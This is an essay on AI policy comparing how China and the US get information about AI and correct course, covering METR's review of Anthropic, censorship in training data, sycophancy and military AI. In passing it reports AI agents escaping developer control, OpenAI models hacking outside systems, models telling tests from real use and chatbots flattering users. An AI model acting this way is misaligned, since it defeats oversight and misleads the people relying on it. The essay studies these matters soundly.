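The pace of AI progress is the hardest decision to classify as reversible or irreversible, because a government gives something up whether it allows or limits fast growth in capabilities. If it allows very fast growth, it cannot later make developers forget what they have learned. It can lift a limit later, but in the meantime it loses the benefits of faster growth, and a rival may overtake it. Like zero-COVID, a limit gives a government more time, and its value depends on how the government uses that time.

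### China's computing boom

In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked a party conference on cities whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. He told officials to consider their debts as well as their growth and big projects. Six weeks later the State Council, China's cabinet, launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through industry, science, health care, education and government. AI Plus has a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) by 2027, and 90 per cent by 2030.

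These messages are compatible, because using AI everywhere doesn't require building data centres everywhere. But a local official can show support for AI by opening a data centre, and officials don't win promotion for deciding not to build one. Adoption is also easy to overstate, since an office that buys a chatbot but never uses it could count as an adopter.

By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to official figures in *全国500座智算中心* ("500 AI computing centres nationwide", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Their capacity had reached 2.45 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). This was about half as much again as the official figure of 1.59 million six months earlier, reported in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing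 power* (2026).

Use of the centres has not kept up with their capacity. A government research institute calculated that customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion hours of chip time the centres could supply in 2025, or 36.8 per cent. At one park in western China, less than a fifth of the racks were filled in a new hall designed for 100,000 Chinese chips. Yet Alibaba's chief executive told investors that almost none of the company's chips were idle.

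Huxiu blames the way local governments measure success. Beijing wanted China to be able to compute without depending on foreign suppliers, but local officials needed something they could count and report, so they pursued investment, racks and planned petaflops. The companies that might rent the machines care about whether a cluster runs reliably and what each answer costs. Dong'e, a single county in Shandong, planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. Even after Xi's question, 119 cities named AI as an industry to develop in their plans for 2026 to 2030, and almost all of the twenty most popular industries each appeared in the plans of more than 90 cities.

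Officials in western China accurately report the server racks they have built, unlike the Chinese officials who invented harvests in 1958. But honest reporting doesn't stop the figures from misleading Beijing, because they measure construction, and Beijing needs to know how much the racks are used.

The problem is much older than AI. *Dictators are plagued by information problems too*, a post by the political scientist Henry Farrell on the blog Programmable Mutter, draws on a book by Jeremy Wallace about how the Chinese state handles information. After Mao, the party promoted officials largely on a few numbers, above all local GDP. That encouraged growth, but it also encouraged officials to build unneeded housing and leave the debt to their successors.

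Farrell was answering a conjecture by the economist Noah Smith that open societies do well when information is hard to get, because they gather more of it. When information is easy to get, Smith suggested, they may waste effort on contests to shout one another down, such as the constant fundraising of American politicians. Autocracies could then have the advantage because they suppress such contests. Farrell replied that competition for promotion in China is also wasteful, though less visible, and that nobody has measured which country wastes more. The data centres support his point about China but don't show how it compares with the United States.

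Reports of empty Chinese data centres may be exaggerated. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities building by building and call the idea that China's data centres are empty one of two "lazy assumptions". They put China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 for the United States at the end of 2026, and found that other published estimates for China differ fifteenfold. Their study counts commercial data centres of every kind, while the official usage figures cover AI computing, much of it in centres that local governments promoted, so both accounts could be right. A Shanghai operator quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) said that surplus and shortage "exist at the same time". The idle chips are often the wrong model or in the wrong region.

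### Has Beijing corrected course?

Beijing has at least improved its information about computing centres. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If the monitoring covers use as well as capacity, the ministry will no longer have to rely on local governments to admit that their centres are empty.

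The policy has changed less. In July 2026 planners began requiring new data centres to be planned together with renewable power, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). This affects where the centres go more than how many there are, and may even favour the poor, windy and sunny provinces that already have much of the idle capacity. Guizhou, which is deep in debt, hosts some of the country's largest centres, according to TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces*. Also in July 2026, *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described Chinese towns and counties scrambling for new projects while many American communities resisted them.

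Beijing has been quicker to correct its regulations. In April 2023 the government published draft rules that required the output of generative AI to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could have guaranteed. Companies and scholars objected, and three months later the final rules required only effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted research that did not reach the public. The government had clearly learned before the rule did any harm. In 2025 the State Council left a general AI law out of its legislative plan after listing one in each of the previous two years. Beijing may have learned that such a law was premature, or it may simply have put growth ahead of regulation.

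### Washington changes direction twice

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. The Commerce Department then proposed a rule to make such reports routine, and METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models, suggested ways to strengthen it. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the rule took effect. The government gave up a source of information about AI companies shortly before they began to speed up.

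According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI had once asked Washington to license powerful models, but by 2025 the federal government was fighting state attempts to regulate them. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order to challenge state laws in court instead. By then the executive branch was making most of the policy, while Congress acted mainly on defence and child safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

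In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped their developers' control in a series of incidents, and some of OpenAI's models broke into outside computer systems. Legislators had already drafted a bipartisan bill in June, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Seven weeks later, its sponsors introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, which the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* called fast for Congress. But by mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

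On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with the White House that promised outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summarised its terms as press ahead and "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

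*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members of Congress had by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It is also the only one that would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The idea of blocking state laws lost ground within six months, since none of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

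Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. If so, the federal government has gone from cancelling a reporting requirement to informally approving releases in less than two years, and Congress passed no statute for either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a federal test before release would be binding only to the extent that the Commerce Department's small testing agency could keep up with every new model.

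### Companies place the largest bets

American governments influence AI more through what they allow than through what they spend. In September 2026 OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, nearly as much as the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act set aside for factories over several years. The same is increasingly true of China. According to Huxiu's figures, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance together planned to invest at least 680 billion yuan in 2026, about twice the size of the whole third phase of the state's Big Fund for chips. Beijing has led on computing centres and chips, but private companies have led on models.

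Private investors lose their own money when a bet fails, so they have a reason to stop that local officials lack. But most of the harm that a dangerous model could do would fall on other people, and a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Company leaders can also ignore warnings from their staff, as governments do. According to a New York Times investigation that Basu cites, OpenAI's executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Soviet officials similarly ignored what engineers had measured in the RBMK's control rods.

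Companies also help write the rules that govern them. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

### What METR saw and could not publish

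The best evidence about the gap between companies and the state comes from Anthropic, because it gave outsiders access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI.

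Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers gave 1.4. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. AI was not yet doing the most important parts of the research by itself.

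METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing them might speed up everyone, including companies that take fewer precautions. But the same reason would apply to almost any evidence that AI research is accelerating, so the public will tend to know least about acceleration when it is greatest.

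Anthropic's private and public wording had already differed that August. Its public risk report said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was accurate but sounded more reassuring than the evidence behind it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected of future models.

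METR is an independent second source of information, which ministers lacked when Britain chose the AGR, and it does criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR evaluates Anthropic by invitation, which gives it a mild form of the yes-man's incentive to withhold criticism. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

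Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this kind of access as a way to be accountable when a company cannot publish everything. The access is probably better than what any other government or public has, but officials still have to take METR's judgement on trust. An obvious improvement, which Congress has not yet required, would be to show the unredacted evidence to government staff bound to secrecy, as inspectors in other industries are. In September, a coalition of campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had any "meaningful insight" into what the models could do.

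The Chinese government has more formal power than the American government to inspect AI companies. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The assessments focus on political and other banned content, which the government fears most, so it learns less about other risks. No outside evaluator is known to have published a study of a Chinese developer with access like METR's, so it is impossible to say whether Chinese companies tell their government more than American companies tell theirs.

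### One person's policy

The United States may also be changing how it makes decisions about AI, which would blur the comparison. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump’s personalist rule*, a newsletter essay, cites the finding by Blattman and colleagues that the growth penalty falls on personalist regimes and argues that the United States is moving in that direction. Trump treats officials throughout the executive branch as extensions of himself, and few Republicans object in public, even to his selling permission to export Nvidia chips for a share of the proceeds. The essay's most relevant example is the firing of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which it likens to killing the messenger. Punishing statisticians for unfavorable numbers raises q, the chance that a false "good" report gets through.

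President Trump announced an AI safety regime as an agreement between himself and a group of chief executives. On the same day, he ordered officials to call AI "Super Intelligence". If companies need the administration's informal approval to release a model, and no statute sets the criteria, they have reason to please the president as well as to make safe models.

However, the Senate defeated the ban on state laws almost unanimously, and California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models that the president could not veto. Reporters exposed what OpenAI's executives had ignored. All three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, though the White House had spent a year attacking such laws. The United States therefore seems to have concentrated decision-making power without yet losing the ability to hear criticism, which is roughly the combination Park's economists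 had until 1979. Whether this lasts could depend on whether the government's AI testers keep their jobs after reporting an unwelcome result.

The essay is also cautious in its claims about China. Its author had expected zero-COVID to begin a decline under a leader nobody could contradict, but China then took the lead in electric cars and batteries.

### Predictions that could fail

The mechanisms from the earlier cases imply different things about AI, and each prediction should state in advance what would count against it.

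| Mechanism | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinates hide bad news from a leader they fear | Beijing learns of failures in its AI programmes later than Washington | Chinese leaders respond publicly to a serious failure before American leaders respond to a similar one |
| A leader with few vetoes can reverse by decree unless he has staked his name on the policy | Beijing drops minor AI programmes within a year of clear evidence, but clings to those Xi has claimed | Minor programmes continue for years, or Xi quickly abandons a major one |
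| Planning for the end of a policy looks disloyal | China leaves a failed AI policy without a fallback ready | Officials publish conditions for ending it and keep staff who can work without AI |
| Fewer constraints allow both better and worse choices | Gains and losses from AI vary more among autocracies than among democracies | The spread is similar across twenty or more countries of each type |

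Bad news has so far reached Beijing sooner than the theory suggests. In 2025 Xi questioned the rush to build computing capacity, and a state institute published figures showing that most of it was idle. Washington learned of the danger in OpenAI's systems after they had broken out. But idle racks embarrass county officials, while a dangerous Chinese model, or proof that self-reliance in AI had failed, would embarrass Xi. The prediction has failed for news about waste, but nobody has been able to test it for news about danger.

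Both governments have a poor record on speed. Xi's doubts did not stop even a fairly minor programme, and local governments were still starting large projects more than a year after his question. Beijing could presumably stop the programme by changing how it promotes officials. If it has not done so by the end of 2027, the claim that autocrats can reverse course by decree will look weak in this case. Washington reached the accord about twenty months after revoking the reporting order, though only a few months after the incidents of summer 2026. The accord is voluntary, however, so if only a binding law counts, the delay continues.

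It is too early to judge how well China has prepared to switch off AI systems, because no major AI policy there has ended. This will become clearer if agencies that have met their AI Plus adoption targets later need to switch a system off. The United States has begun limited preparations. The White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but this falls far short of a plan for public services that have come to depend on AI.

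Variation in results will take longest to measure, probably until the 2030s, and growth figures from autocracies would again need to be checked against satellite data on night lights. If governments everywhere rely on a handful of AI models from the same few companies, a flaw in one model would affect democracies and autocracies together, and their results would vary less than the history of national bets suggests.

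### When change outruns correction

All of these delays matter more when the technology improves faster. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's February and August reports about three months after each appeared. If Anthropic's models now improve at twice the old rate, three months contain as much progress as six used to, so a reviewer would have to finish in six weeks to be as current as before. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's central estimate of the speedup, that is three years of progress at the old rate, with a range of about two to four and a half years.

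Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure, and Anthropic's models increasingly reach the top of the scale on the tests in the company's index. Legal definitions also become outdated. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a law that identifies dangerous models by counting operations could miss that kind of acceleration. Beijing's monitoring of computing power has the same limitation, because it shows how many machines are running but not what the models on them can do.

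Governments can shorten the delay by deciding in advance. Australia published the vaccination rates at which it would reopen months before it reached them. An AI law could similarly set a limit that takes effect at a given level of capability unless officials vote to lift it. This would help an autocracy as much as a democracy, since nobody would have to tell the leader that his policy had failed. But it requires a number that people cannot easily dispute, such as Australia's count of vaccinated adults. Measures of the speed-up in AI research are easier to dispute. Anthropic said the speed-up had "not yet" reached two, METR calculated 1.97 from a private indicator, and METR's own estimate of the pace of improvement ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions.

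## AI advice to rulers and military AI

Governments also use AI, and some of the decisions it could inform, especially in war, cannot be undone. If autocracies go wrong mainly because subordinates hide bad news, using AI to analyze the evidence directly might solve that problem. In 2018, the historian Yuval Harari similarly argued that autocrats' desire to gather all information in one place had been a handicap in the twentieth century, but that machine learning could turn it into an advantage.

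### Why AI might deepen a ruler's delusions

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, reached the opposite conclusion. They start from the fact that every government has to find out whether its policies work. Voters, opposition parties and newspapers tell an elected government, though often badly. An autocrat who punishes critics has to rely on officials, secret surveys and a few statistics.

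Machine learning finds patterns in the data people give it, and its predictions are scored against a goal people choose. Amazon trained a hiring tool on recruiters' past decisions, and the tool marked women down because the recruiters had. Such errors can also reinforce themselves. If software sends police to districts with many past arrests, officers make more arrests there, and the new figures seem to confirm the software's predictions.

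In an autocracy, fear and censorship distort the data an AI system uses, and its goal reflects the leader's ideology. Its advice therefore repeats the leader's assumptions, which seem more authoritative because a computer produced them. Democracies use biased AI systems too, but people who lose out can complain, sue or protest. In an autocracy, the officials who run the system either share its biases or are afraid to point them out.

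One of the essay's examples supports both sides. Xi Jinping credited big data and AI with helping his campaign against rural poverty, but some officials had met their targets by moving villagers into city flats, where the villagers fell back into poverty. The technology had not stopped the officials from cheating, but Xi found out and publicly questioned uniform numerical targets.

The example from the first section shows how an AI that only repeats officials' errors could do harm. Suppose a programme is equally likely to be good or bad, and officials always report good programmes as good but also report bad ones as good half the time. A "good" report then makes it 67 per cent likely that the programme is good. If an independent source with the same error rate agreed, the likelihood would rise to 80 per cent. An AI trained on the officials' past reports repeats their errors, so its agreement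 adds no evidence and the likelihood stays at 67 per cent. A ruler who treats the AI as independent will believe the likelihood is 80 per cent, and will discount the officials' reports less than he did before.

### Models trained on censored text

In 2023 Farrell called the essay's claims "plausibility claims" and pointed to better evidence from the political scientist Eddie Yang. According to Farrell (2023), *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang scored ten million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a Chinese company's model for detecting sensitive content. Yang found that training such models on more censored posts barely improved them, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control, improved them significantly.

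In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem" in which the more a government represses people, the less they reveal and the less a model can learn from them. Foreign posts fill only part of the gap, because Chinese speakers abroad don't talk about politics as people in China would if they could. Yang tested software for censorship, not for advising leaders, but a model that misses discontent also cannot be used to warn leaders about it.

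Chatbots may not escape this problem, even though developers train them on text from all over the world, because states can influence that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of Chinese-language training text for wording from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found it in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

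The researchers then gave a small open model extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Commercial American models showed a similar tilt. When GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in Chinese and English, human judges who did not know which answer was which rated the Chinese one more favourable to Beijing 75 per cent of the time. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models gave more favourable answers about governments in the local language where the press was less free. This last finding is only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data they train on. The experiment with scripted news is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the training.

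Chinese developers also restrict their models on purpose. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models BaiChuan and DeepSeek refused 60 per cent and about 36 per cent of them, while no American model refused more than 3 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on less sensitive topics, and was larger than the gap between answers in Chinese and English. Pan and Xu therefore think that regulation explains more of the gap between models than training data does, although their study cannot prove this. Most of the models they tested date from 2023.

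The official line can also enter a model's reasoning. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all six Chinese models it tested failed a set of questions about Taiwan's status. DeepSeek R1 scored zero, and its written reasoning included the need to convey the One China principle accurately. Because Taiwan's status is disputed, these scores partly measure political agreement. But an official who read R1's reasoning to check its answer would find party doctrine among the steps.

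Xi himself may still get uncensored answers. The Chinese leadership has long received internal bulletins with news that the public papers cannot print, and it could order an unrestricted model just as easily. The officials and analysts below him are more likely to get censored answers if they use public models to draft the reports he reads. Refusals are also easier to fix than self-censorship, because a company can remove refusals if the leadership asks, but nobody can recover complaints that people never dared to write.

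### Sensors that bypass officials

Sensors, unlike officials, have no motive to mislead a ruler. The best evidence that they can reduce information distortion comes from air pollution data in China. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied what happened when the government replaced local readings with automatic monitors. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of dust and soot, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. The air had not changed overnight, so the earlier figures must have been too low.

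Officials then had a reason to interfere with the machines. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into a monitor's air intake, and a court later convicted them. Tampering with a sensor takes more effort than inventing a number, and it leaves evidence.

Satellites could have exposed the false harvests of 1958 by showing Mao fields with far less grain than the reports described. They would have done little about Lysenko, the Soviet reactor's control rods or zero-COVID in 2022, because in those cases the people in charge did not act on evidence that already existed.

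People also have to interpret what a monitoring system reports. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, note that every alarm needs a threshold, and that officials can hide alerts when their superiors want stability or inflate them when they want vigilance. In 2022, officials in Henan turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. The abuse became public, and the authorities punished several officials within about ten days, so even this kind of manipulation can be corrected when enough people notice.

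Anastasopoulos and Lian also object that screening for rare threats always produces many false alarms, though better models reduce the number. If a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will wrongly flag about 10,000. They conclude that AI hides the autocrat's knowledge problem instead of solving it.

That conclusion is too broad, because it comes from the search for dissidents, who are rare. A satellite measuring wheat gets a reading from every field. Machines should therefore help autocrats most with harvests, pollution and electricity use, and least with rare dangers and opinions that people hide. A technology bet usually needs both kinds of information. For example, sensors can show that a data centre is idle, but not that its engineers think the project is hopeless.

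### Flattery

Chatbots can also behave like yes-men. Developers train them partly on which answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A rater who cannot check the truth may end up rewarding agreement, like the boss in Prendergast's model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it agreed with users and praised them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

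*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than the humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, participants who received flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel, yet they rated those answers as better. The experiments concerned personal disputes, so it is a guess that heads of government would react in the same way.

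A president and a dictator can use the same chatbot, with the same tendency to flatter. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, and newspapers and AI researchers criticised him within days. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether Xi does the same. Flattery probably does the most damage to a personalist ruler because few other people contradict him. But an elected leader who ignores critics is also vulnerable, because a chatbot will agree at any hour, whereas an aide may resign in protest.

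Democratic governments can also influence the answers they get from AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Unlike China's rules, the order does not restrict what companies offer the public, but it gives suppliers a reason to guess which answers the president would consider neutral.

### Regime type and misjudged wars

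Leaders cannot test a war before starting it or bring back the people it kills. Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) found that personalist rulers started more military disputes than democracies did between 1946 and 1999, while civilian regimes whose party elites could punish the leader started about as many as democracies. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), she found that personalist rulers were more likely to lose their wars but less likely to lose office afterwards. Her explanation is partly that such rulers get bad information and partly that they tend to be more ambitious and more comfortable with violence.

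Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued in *Democracies at War* (2002) that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully, because voters punish defeat and public debate exposes bad plans. In their data, which begin in 1816, democracies won 93 per cent of the wars they started, and dictatorships won 60 per cent.

Alexander Downes disputed this in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009). Reiter and Stam had left out wars that ended in a draw and had not separated countries that joined a war later from those involved at the start. When Downes corrected for both, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Downes also described how President Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965 because he feared that losing South Vietnam would wreck his programme at home. Open debate and better intelligence could not have corrected Johnson's judgement of the war, since he already doubted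 that escalation would succeed. Weeks's distinction between types of autocracy is therefore better supported than the claim that democracies are more likely to win wars.

President Putin misjudged Ukraine's resistance when Russia invaded in 2022, but this mistake was not peculiar to autocracies. American officials, who had excellent intelligence about Russia's plans, also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, though Putin was the one who acted on the misjudgement. Russian forces retreated from around Kyiv about five weeks into the war. The invasion still looks like the decision of a misinformed personalist ruler. Three days before it began, Putin questioned his security council on television and told his stammering foreign-intelligence chief to speak plainly. Egorov and Sonin blame such mistakes on the cycle of repression and loyal appointments described in the first section. They add in their survey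 that the ministries, intelligence services and military units that collect information in a democracy often do the opposite under a dictator.

Some political scientists think dictators are usually underrated, since many learn to read foreign adversaries better over time. Autocrats often notice weaknesses in their information and fix the ones that are politically safe to fix. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, found that Soviet leaders knew the KGB's reports on the United States were biased and relied more on their own meetings with Americans. But this learning takes years, and a leader who misjudges an invasion may not get a second attempt.

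A dictator's AI may give him a more accurate picture of his adversaries than of his own citizens, because foreign countries publish far more uncensored text about themselves than a frightened population does. Whether he benefits depends on what he asks. The surviving records of Hitler's military conferences show generals answering his questions and making detailed suggestions, but not telling him how badly the eastern front as a whole was going. A chatbot that answers only the questions a dictator asks would also fail to tell him about problems he didn't ask about.

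McCauley (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, expects AI to change how leaders decide to go to war as well as how armies fight. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had three leading models play 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them. This does not predict how often real crises would end that way, because the models faced no real consequences and a real leader could reject their advice. However, it is evidence against the idea that AI advice will be naturally cautious.

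### Replacing officers with machines

A ruler who fears his own army has a special reason to automate it. Officers can stage a coup or refuse an order. In August 1991, the Soviet special forces unit Alpha refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup. A weapon that selects its own targets would remove that check. If this reasoning is right, we would expect personalist rulers to hand over more decisions to machines than elected leaders do.

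Autocracies may not automate their militaries more than democracies do. A ruler who automated would still depend on whoever writes and maintains the software, and he may find programmers harder to watch than generals. Nobody has yet compared many countries to see whether autocracies automate more. The best historical case is Perimeter, a Soviet system of the 1980s that could order a nuclear counterattack if an American strike killed the leadership. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered making it fully automatic but left the last decision to a few officers in a bunker.

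Those planners feared losing their missiles and leaders in a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues more generally that countries confident of being able to strike back are less likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. That explanation doesn't depend on whether a country holds elections. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a US version of Perimeter because new missiles were leaving presidents less time to decide. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a ruler can fear both his enemies and his officers.

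Soviet experience also shows why human judgement matters. In September 1983 a satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert. Sensor data can be wrong even when nobody is lying, and in this case an officer protected an autocracy from such an error by trusting his own judgement over the machine's.

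The nuclear powers have made different promises about keeping people in control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Congress wrote a similar policy into a defence law two years later. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join that statement. Its nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to the president but does not define what part machines may play in advising him or carrying out his order. In 2011 the commander of its missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

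These promises cover only the final decision to launch. Before that, an AI could misread radar data or recommend a target, and a president with ten minutes to decide can do little to check it. For conventional weapons, American policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can allow a weapon to choose targets after a person activates it. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* predicts that the military will come to depend on AI whatever its policy, because defences are starting to react faster than people can.

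In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until someone deploys the model. Generals in every kind of regime face this problem. In a democracy, civilian critics can at least point it out, but military secrecy keeps much of the evidence from them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

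The most public argument about military AI so far was between the American government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its model Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

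The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk when it could have simply let the contract end. The designation is for suppliers whose products might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with the company, barred other contractors from using Anthropic on Pentagon work and ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon contradicted itself by also requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

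Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two laws to designate it a supply-chain risk. Later that month, a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation and called the government's reading of the law an "Orwellian notion", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other. It accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), but did not want judges to manage the military's access to AI during a war. As a result, Anthropic could work for other federal agencies but not for the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk.

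The final rulings conflicted too. In August the California court found that the designation it reviewed was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk.

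On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending in November.

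It isn't obvious whose error needed correcting. Unlike Anthropic's executives, the government was elected. An army also has good reason not to depend on software whose maker could change it or limit its use during a war, a concern the majority accepted. But that is mainly a reason to buy from someone else, and a weaker reason to stop other contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. The California court concluded that the government had been punishing Anthropic for what it said.

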